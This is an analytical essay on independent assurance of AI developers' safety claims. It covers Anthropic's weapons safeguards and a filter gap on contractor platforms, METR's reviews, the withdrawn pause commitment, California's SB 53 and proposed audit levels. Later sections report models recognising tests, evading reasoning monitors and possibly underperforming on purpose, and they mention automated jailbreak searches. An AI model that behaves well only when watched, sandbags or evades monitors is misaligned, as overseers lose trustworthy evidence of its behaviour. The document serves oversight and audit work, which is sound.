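A claim that safeguards are adequate can depend on many measures. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons on a set of protections called ASL-3. These include classifiers, AI filters that read conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also vets users who are exempt from the filters, guards against theft of its models, and pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards.

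For the rating to remain valid until the next report, four conditions have to hold:

| Condition | Did Anthropic state it? | How does Anthropic test it? | What requires an early public analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models do not become much more useful for making weapons | Yes | Tests of each model's knowledge and skills | Public release of a significantly more capable model |
| Attackers do not become much better at jailbreaks | Yes, with a warning that they adapt | Paid jailbreak hunts and intelligence on threats | Nothing specific |
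| The filters cover every way of reaching the models | Not for the platforms its contractors used | The February report left these platforms out | Nothing specific |
| The filters keep working as well as they did in tests | Yes | Repeated attacks by staff and outsiders | Nothing specific |

The policy also requires an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an unreleased model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) or automated research. The rule does not mention weapons. Neither rule for early analyses covers a new jailbreak or a broken filter. Anthropic can report those in the next regular Risk Report, up to six months later.

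Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies warn investors about things they don't expect to happen, so this warning does not contradict the roadmap. An assurer could still ask Anthropic to state the risk next to its expectation that current protections will remain sufficient.

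Anthropic's earlier pilot report handled this condition well. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic (2025) based its argument on Claude Opus 4 and listed the criteria a later model would have to meet for the argument to cover it too. It then checked newer models against these criteria and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. A reader could use such a list to tell when the conclusion no longer applied.

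Anthropic has good new evidence on attackers' skill, but it has both favorable and unfavorable implications. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with human participants in its paid jailbreak hunts, using eight questions and three generations of biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human hunts had taken weeks or months.

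Anthropic can use this system to find and fix weaknesses sooner, but an attacker with similar tools could also find them sooner. Months of resistance to human jailbreakers are therefore no longer good evidence that a filter will last until the next report. An assurer should ask whether the rating is based on human or automated attackers.

The condition about how people reach the models had already failed when Anthropic published its February rating. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic.

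Anthropic later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors wrote. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests, which left 62. Staff read those 62, plus 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but an assurer would also want people to read a random sample of the transcripts the model did not flag, to estimate how many high-risk ones it missed.

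Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It still changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

An average success rate can hide this kind of failure. Suppose filters stop 99% of dangerous requests wherever they run, and they cover 98% of all traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic, the filters stop about 97% of them (0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.970). But an attacker who finds the uncovered 2% can send every request through it unfiltered.

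An assurer might have found the gap with a simple procedure. It could have obtained a list of every way to reach the models, checked the list against payment and login records, and sent a harmless test message through each route to see whether the filter responded. These checks would not have required knowledge of biology or a view about the future.

**The filters' performance.** A filter that passes its tests can still fail if someone reaches the model through a different route. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

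The public learned about both incidents on 14 August, about four months after they ended. The policy would be stronger if it required a public correction within 30 days whenever Anthropic discovered that a safeguard that a current rating relies on had not been running. Anthropic could leave out details that would help attackers.

After adding such a rule, Anthropic could claim that the filters will run on every listed model and route and pass named tests until the next report is due in mid-February 2027, unless a listed event ends the claim early. That claim would be specific enough for an assurer to examine.

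### A security goal that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's roadmap goals are easier to examine. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced a study of isolated networks, which would cut off its most important computers from outside connections to protect its models from the world's best-equipped attackers. The company aimed to list the necessary parts and estimate the costs and timelines by 15 May. Anthropic's *Previous goals* contains the different versions of this goal.

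An assurer could apply the tests used for ABC's net zero target:

- **Existence.** The goal was real and public, and all full-time staff could see an unredacted roadmap. The assurer could compare it with internal project plans.
- **Intent.** Anthropic intended to finish the study, but warned that it might later give the wider project lower priority.
- **Ability.** The company could list parts and estimate costs without inventing anything. It did come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but finding that out was part of the study's purpose.
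- **Resources.** This was the weak point. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September because it wanted to use the resources for more urgent security improvements. In April an assurer could have asked which staff were assigned to the study and which projects could take them away.

The delay may have been the right decision. Anthropic argued that the other work would improve safety more, and a company that never changes its priorities would probably be less safe. But readers had no staffing information that would have shown them how easily the date could change.

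In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built a prototype and listed the necessary controls, which went beyond the original study in some respects. But it had not focused on physical security, which was part of the planned prototype. An assurer would probably accept the claim of broad success only if the company kept stating that exception alongside the claim.

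Anthropic has now closed several of its goals:

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Start one to three long-range security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Isolated networks study | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
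| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as complete on 8 July |
| Checks on the models' alignment and training data | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

This is a fairly good record, and Anthropic is more open about its failures than the many companies that silently stopped reporting on their emissions targets. For the retired goal, it admitted it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also said it had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed.

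Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met its goals. The jailbreak goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic published used only biological weapons filters. Anthropic also set the test of success, which was a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the outside participants. An assurer could rerun some of the 24 comparisons and ask for the missing comparisons on chemical weapons filters.

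The goals also measure work done rather than risk, so Anthropic could meet all of them and still face a higher risk if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

### METR's outside reviews

METR, which measures time horizons, has published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. In these documents, "sabotage" means a model secretly undermining the work of the people or organisation using it.

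| Date of review | Subject | What METR received |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February Risk Report | Evidence from the March review and further evidence |
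| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August Risk Report | The internal version of the report only |

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) broadly supported this rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and METR's methods would not have stopped a developer trying to manipulate the review. A review with these limits would not normally be enough for reasonable assurance.

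The March and May reviews each came in two versions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed both the text Anthropic had published in February and a revised text it had received on 3 March, and expected the public report to change accordingly. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, because Anthropic planned to change its report. This process probably improved the reports, but readers had to work out which review applied to which text, whereas an assurer normally reports on one final version.

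The most serious disagreement is over the risk from automated research, which Anthropic's February report rated as very low. METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This conclusion does not mean METR thought the risk was high. Under ISAE 3400, such a finding would require the auditor to issue an adverse opinion or withdraw from the engagement.

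The October review came 67 days after the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed minor wording and some details in response to Anthropic's comments, but none of its conclusions.

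These terms were weaker than those Anthropic has set for the outside reviews its policy requires. Those reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The terms were also weaker than those of an industry-wide pilot that METR had run earlier in the year. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the developers in that pilot had no right to approve the industry-level report, though METR adds that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

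A veto over publication matters even if the company never uses it. A reviewer may soften its criticism to avoid a veto, and readers see only published reviews, so they cannot tell whether the company has blocked others. METR's disclosure helps readers assess the review it published, but they would need a list of all the reviews the company had commissioned to rule out blocked ones.

Anthropic also had its own model review the August misalignment section. The Next Web reports that an instance of Claude Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes checking a draft, with access to the company's internal messages, documents and code. The model called the section largely faithful but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was highly informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

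Claude therefore had much more access to the company's records than METR had in October, but it was reviewing an assessment of Claude models on behalf of the company that trained it. An assurer needs both access and independence. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, and METR expects different terms in future.

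METR also has less to measure the reports against than an assurer would. Anthropic asks reviewers to judge its reasoning, the overall risk and its redactions, but no published criteria define how much evidence a rating of "very low" requires. METR gives its own view on whether the argument works, which can be more informative than a standard assurance conclusion. But another qualified reviewer could disagree without either having made a mistake.

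None of the four reviews covers the weapons safeguards, where Anthropic found the contractor problem. The misalignment section covers only current models, though it considers how they might affect the training of later ones. Mowshowitz would like future reports to assess the risks from future models too.

### The withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier promise was much stronger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed this unconditional promise on 24 February 2026.

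Anthropic's main argument was that the risk to society depends on all developers. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

It replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if necessary in two situations:

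- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for their safety. It must then match or exceed their overall protection.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, the case Anthropic worries about most. Anthropic may still pause voluntarily. Its board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to continue depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic also decides which situation applies, often with little information about its competitors.

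GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem right. The new policy describes Anthropic's likely behaviour more accurately, but that does not help someone who joined the company because of the old one.

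The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the withdrawn commitment. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people signed the statement, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners.

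The signatures show that many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but they are not evidence of how risky the models are. Anthropic could reply that its argument about competitors would justify developing these models even if they are dangerous. The critics would answer that every developer can make this argument, and that each one that continues gives the others another reason to continue.

### What assurance of a changeable commitment is worth

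In January 2026, an assurer could have correctly reported that Anthropic's board had adopted the old commitment and that staff were following it, but a reader who expected that to remain true for the rest of the year would have been wrong within two months.

The assurance would still have had some value, because it could have shown whether Anthropic was keeping its promise at the time and would have given the public a reliable record against which to judge the change. A promise can also influence a company's behaviour even if the company is free to withdraw it. Anthropic believes that its public commitments help its teams coordinate, and it credits the old policy with getting the ASL-3 protections built.

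But the assurer would have to report how easily the promise could change. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give outsiders advance notice.

A notice period would make the assurance much more useful. For example, Anthropic could promise that any change that weakens a commitment will take effect only after 90 days' notice and will not apply to models already in training. An assurer could then tell readers that the commitment will last at least that long unless Anthropic breaks its own rules. Giving the Trust a veto over such changes would also help, if the Trust is independent enough to use it.

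### California's rule on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and adds a legal penalty for some false claims about AI risk. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

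California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy uses the term more loosely, for the most severe harms, and Anthropic covers the legal definition in separate documents. A "very low" rating in a Risk Report therefore does not necessarily mean that catastrophic risk is very low under the legal definition.

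The prohibition does not apply to a developer's statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a careless claim would meet only the first condition. The exception resembles Australia's reasonable-grounds rule, but without the presumption against the company. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, and the office would probably have to get evidence of the developer's grounds from the developer.

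Anthropic's February weapons rating illustrates how the exception might work. The rating was based on incomplete information about where the filters were running, and Anthropic later corrected it. If nobody responsible for the report knew about the gap, Anthropic could argue strongly that it acted in good faith. Whether the rating was reasonable would depend on what checks a careful developer would have made before publishing it. The attorney general would also have to show that the difference between "very low" and "low" was material.

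An assurance report could be evidence for either side. A developer could use it to show that someone independent had tested its assumptions. But if the assurer had warned that nobody had checked the contractor platforms and the developer had published the rating anyway, the report would make that rating much harder to defend.

SB 53 also makes some promises enforceable until the developer changes them. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise that appears only in the policy or the roadmap may not be enforceable under SB 53.

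The maximum fine is also small for a company that raised more than $81 billion in its November share sale. Bad publicity and the risk of losing customers may matter more, and both depend on someone discovering that a statement was misleading.

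## A proposal to audit AI developers at four levels of assurance

Anthropic and METR settled the terms of each review separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes replacing such arrangements with standard levels of audit. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much the assurer could see and how hard it would have been to deceive the assurer.

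The paper has 48 authors from universities, policy institutes and organisations that test AI models. Only the lead author, Miles Brundage, necessarily endorses all of it. Fortune (2026) describes him as a former OpenAI policy researcher who launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits, in the month the paper was published. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess developers and would probably get more work if audits became common. AVERI does not plan to become a regular auditor, though Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, mentions plans for pilot audits.

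In the paper, an audit means that an independent party uses deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or leaks, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The assurer should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead readers about the rest. An assurer could test a public chatbot, find that its filters work, and never learn that contractors use the same model without them, as contractors at Anthropic did. The filters also give no protection if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere.

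### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Access | What the assurer could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Glaring problems | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, "moderate" | Months | Internal safety arguments, decision records, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
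| AAL-3, "high" | Several years | All models and their inner workings, any decision or document, continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, "very high" | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Active deception by a determined company | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

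Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of 2026, and thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The two highest levels are difficult because the assurer has to establish that nothing is missing. If a developer's records account for 95% of its chips, the assurer needs to know whether the other 5% could train a dangerous model. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods for such problems in May, according to the organisers' recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One of these methods is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data.

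### A different scale from limited and reasonable assurance

The AALs differ in how much access the assurer has and how reliable its findings would be if someone tried to deceive it, whereas limited and reasonable assurance differ in how much work the assurer does and how it words its conclusion.

An engagement can therefore be high on one scale and low on the other. An assurer with AAL-3 access could read every message in the company and still not know which jailbreaks people will invent in the future, so it might give only limited assurance on an assumption about them. Another assurer who had never used the company's models could give reasonable assurance that a published roadmap matches the one the board approved.

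The labels are likely to confuse people. "Moderate" means roughly limited assurance in ISAE 3400, but in the new scheme it is one level above "limited". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. A developer that advertises "limited assurance" should have to name the scale it is using.

### How long a conclusion lasts

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Nobody can do this for a forecast before the date it covers. Their example conclusions for the four levels are all about the past or the present. At AAL-2, for instance, the assurer confirms that it reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its own release procedure.

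The proposal deals with the future mainly by limiting how long a conclusion stays valid. A correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools. Each conclusion should therefore list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and expire when one of them changes materially. The assurer would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release, and monitor the fastest changes automatically.

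But nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to void the report. If every change voids it, a developer that adjusts its filters weekly will almost never have a valid report. If only "major" changes count, the developer may decide that none of them are major. A test score would be a better trigger. For example, the report could lapse if the share of dangerous requests that the filter stops falls two percentage points below that of the version the assurer examined.

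At AAL-4, the assurer should detect a broken assumption before it causes significant harm. This would reduce the need for prediction. If the assurer will know within an hour that a filter has stopped, it does not have to judge in December whether the filter will still be running in May. But someone has to be able to act within that hour, and monitoring cannot recover a stolen model. Monitoring also does not help a regulator who needs to know today when a dangerous capability will arrive.

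### Pilots since January

METR's pilot in February and March was an early test of wider access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

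- **Apollo Research.** Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control.
- **METR.** It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Transluce.** It will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's alignment tests.
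- **Goodfire.** It will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

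Apollo's team may talk to OpenAI's employees, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This right is valuable because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

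Apollo's pilot is close to AAL-2 in length and depth but covers only one kind of risk. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they will provide little evidence on whether filters stop outsiders from getting help with weapons.

### Whether an assurer could accept the work

The preconditions for an assurance engagement apply to AI developers' claims too. The following table applies them to the forecast "we do not expect any of our models to cross our cyberattack threshold within six months" and to the claim "our safeguards will remain adequate until the next report."

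| Precondition | Capability forecast | Safeguards claim |
|---|---|---|
| Management has a reasonable basis | Possible, if it has tested its newest models and considered faster trends | Possible for the safeguards' present condition; weaker for future attackers |
| The assurer can evaluate the subject consistently | Yes, if the threshold is measurable | Only after the developer defines "adequate" and gives an end date |
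| Suitable criteria | The developer's own threshold, if it has evidence linking it to danger | The developer's own tests and pass marks, if it can justify them |
| Obtainable evidence | Yes, with access to unreleased models and training plans | Yes for current performance; indirect for the coming months |
| A rational purpose | Helps a regulator decide when safeguards must be ready | Doubtful if readers will take it as a promise of safety |

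An assurer could accept the forecast more easily than the safeguards claim, which it would have to refuse until the developer made it more specific.

### No agreed criteria for "adequate"

Brundage and colleagues write that there are no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing these systems. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations either.

Some rules for assessors do exist. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers matters such as independence, access and limits on publication. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or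 falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

These documents mostly concern how assessors should work. An assurer also needs to know what result is good enough, such as whether a filter must stop 95% of dangerous requests or 99.9%. Brundage and colleagues want assurers to be free to define their own metrics and criteria. Assurers then don't have to use a company's easy tests, but readers can't compare two developers if each assurer chooses its own pass mark.

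Someone could measure how serious this problem is by giving several assurers the same file and checking whether they reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking this kind of agreement. If assurers often disagreed, the criteria would not be reliable enough for an assurance engagement.

### Evidence from models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, the safety document published with GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

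Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a related problem that Transluce found in August. Transluce's researchers gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

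The danger for a capability forecast is that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. If a model can complete 16-hour tasks but appears to manage only 8-hour ones, the developer's forecast starts one doubling too low. It will then predict each level of ability four months too late if ability doubles every four months, or seven months too late if it doubles every seven. Either error could undermine a claim about the next six months.

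A model's ability to detect tests only partly undermines the evidence for the safeguards claim. A filter is usually a separate system that checks conversations, so an assurer can test whether it blocks a message even if the main model detects the test. But developers also rely on the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. If it refuses 99 out of 100 in an obvious test and 90 when the same requests are hidden in ordinary work, the assurer should use the second figure.

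An assurer could send requests through ordinary customer accounts and examine records of real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, warns that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. The assurer could also measure how easily a model detects tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulate a model's work as a research assistant in an AI lab to examine whether it sabotages safety research and whether it can distinguish the simulation from real use. If a model can easily tell the difference, an assurer has little reason to rely on its good behaviour in the simulation.

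Even without this problem, results can depend on the assurer's choices. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR handled the data. Two competent assurers could have reported different horizons from the same test runs.

Testing only the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The assurer therefore also needs evidence from training and internal use for both claims.

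### Too few independent assurers

METR counts 12 developers with safety policies. Suppose each needed two examinations a year, each by a team the size of Apollo's:

12 developers × 2 examinations × 6 people × 4 months = 576 months of work

That is 48 people working full time, but Apollo's team examines only one kind of risk. If weapons, cyberattacks and theft each needed a similar team, the total would be about 190 people, many of them with rare skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

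Independence requirements reduce the supply of assurers further. Many people with the right skills own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead assurers from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They also note that auditors in other fields often have to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their income. An assurer with six clients paying equal amounts would get about 17% of its income from each, above both limits, and there are few frontier developers.

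Evidence from pollution audits suggests that who pays the auditor matters, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer would have to pay. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Assessors who work inside the company face a different pressure. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that giving them desks beside the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

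Goodfire's work may not count as assurance, because its main audience is the company's own researchers. This makes it closer to consulting, which can still improve safety. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assurer has a conflict of interest if a client might buy it.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessments would suit fast-changing models but would need even more people than two examinations a year.

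### A specimen conclusion

The following illustration borrows the split form of ISAE 3400. The developer, dates and figures are invented, and no assurer has issued such a report.

> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY**
>
> We examined management's claim of 15 December 2026 that its safeguards against misuse for biological weapons will remain adequate until its next report. "Adequate" means that the filters will run on every route in Schedule A and stop at least 950 of the 1,000 test requests in Schedule B. Management is responsible for the claim, its assumptions and these criteria. We give limited assurance on the assumptions in Schedule C. Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that they fail to provide a reasonable basis for the claim. We give reasonable assurance on the claim's preparation. In our opinion, management has properly prepared the claim from those assumptions and presented it in accordance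 with the criteria, in all material respects. We give no opinion on whether the safeguards will prevent an attack, and they may fail even if they pass every test. This report expires on 15 June 2027, or earlier if management releases a more capable model than those in Schedule A, anyone can reach a listed model without the filters, the filters stop fewer than 950 test requests, or management weakens a safeguard or changes a test. Management has agreed to tell us of any such event within two days and to publish a notice that this report no longer applies.

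The duty to notify is essential because an assurer normally has no duty to keep looking for new facts after signing the report. A developer could still fail to notice an event or conceal one, so the report should also state the AAL. At AAL-2, the assurer would at least check that the developer was deploying the models and systems the assurer had examined.

### A finding that would force an adverse conclusion

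Suppose management assumes in Schedule C that attackers will need at least 30 days to find a general jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous requests. Its evidence is a paid competition in which the fastest person took 40 days. Management also says its staff will find and fix any such weakness within 14 days.

The assurer runs an automated search and finds a general jailbreak in two days. When the jailbreak is used, the filters stop only 600 of the 1,000 test requests. Management fixes the weakness, but two days later the search finds another. The first jailbreak could have been an isolated fault, but finding a second is good evidence that the 30-day assumption is wrong, because an attacker with similar tools could use a jailbreak for up to 12 days before the promised fix.

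If management keeps the assumption, the assurer must give an adverse conclusion or withdraw. It could write:

> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY**
>
> In our opinion, the assumption that attackers will need at least 30 days does not provide a reasonable basis for the claim, because we found two general jailbreaks, each in two days.

Management could avoid this by improving the filters until repeated searches fail, or by withdrawing the claim. Warning that attackers may adapt would not be enough, because the assurer already has evidence that the filters do not meet the claim's criteria.

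An attack in March that nobody could reasonably have foreseen would void the report from that date, but it would not mean the report was wrong when the assurer signed it.

### The danger of false comfort

Critics could accept all of this and still object to publishing such a report. An investor can spread money across many companies and survive one bad audit, but a single failure that leads to a biological attack could kill a great many people.

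Tests cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose the filters stop all 1,000 test attacks. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%. If attackers made 1,000 independent attempts of the same kind, the chance that at least one would succeed could be as high as 95% (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Real attackers may also invent methods that the tests did not include.

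The dangers that remain after a clean report are the ones the assurer was least able to find, such as an unlisted route to harm, a lie by management or a model that behaves well only in tests. Readers may still become less cautious after seeing such a report. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent expectation gap in financial auditing, whose history includes Enron and Wirecard. They also write that a very sceptical reader would not rely even on AAL-3, which is not yet available, in very high-stakes situations.

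The specimen also gives only limited assurance on the assumptions behind a catastrophic risk claim. If such a claim needs reasonable assurance, as ISSA 5000 suggests for the most serious cases, the assurer should perhaps refuse the work.

Defenders can reply that refusing the work would not stop the developer from releasing the model, and would leave readers with only the developer's own claim, which nobody independent had tested. Government testers in Britain and the United States have already found problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues also draw the opposite lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they blame on too much self-certification and deference to the company.

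An assurance report can do more harm than good, depending on how people use it. Suppose each release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and an assurer's findings reduce this to 0.8%. The benefit disappears if the report makes the developer or its regulator confident enough to allow 25% more releases of equal risk (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Nobody has measured how much assurance reduces the risk of each AI release or how many additional releases it encourages.

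The reply is convincing for a regulator or a board that can question the assurer and see the unredacted findings. It is much less convincing for a public badge, because most readers would see the word "adequate" but not the schedules. The PCAOB's restriction on projections suggests a compromise. The full report would go only to people who can question management, and the public would get any adverse findings, the expiry date and a notice if the report lapses. A regulator could then block a release that had no valid report, but should not approve a release merely because its report was clean.
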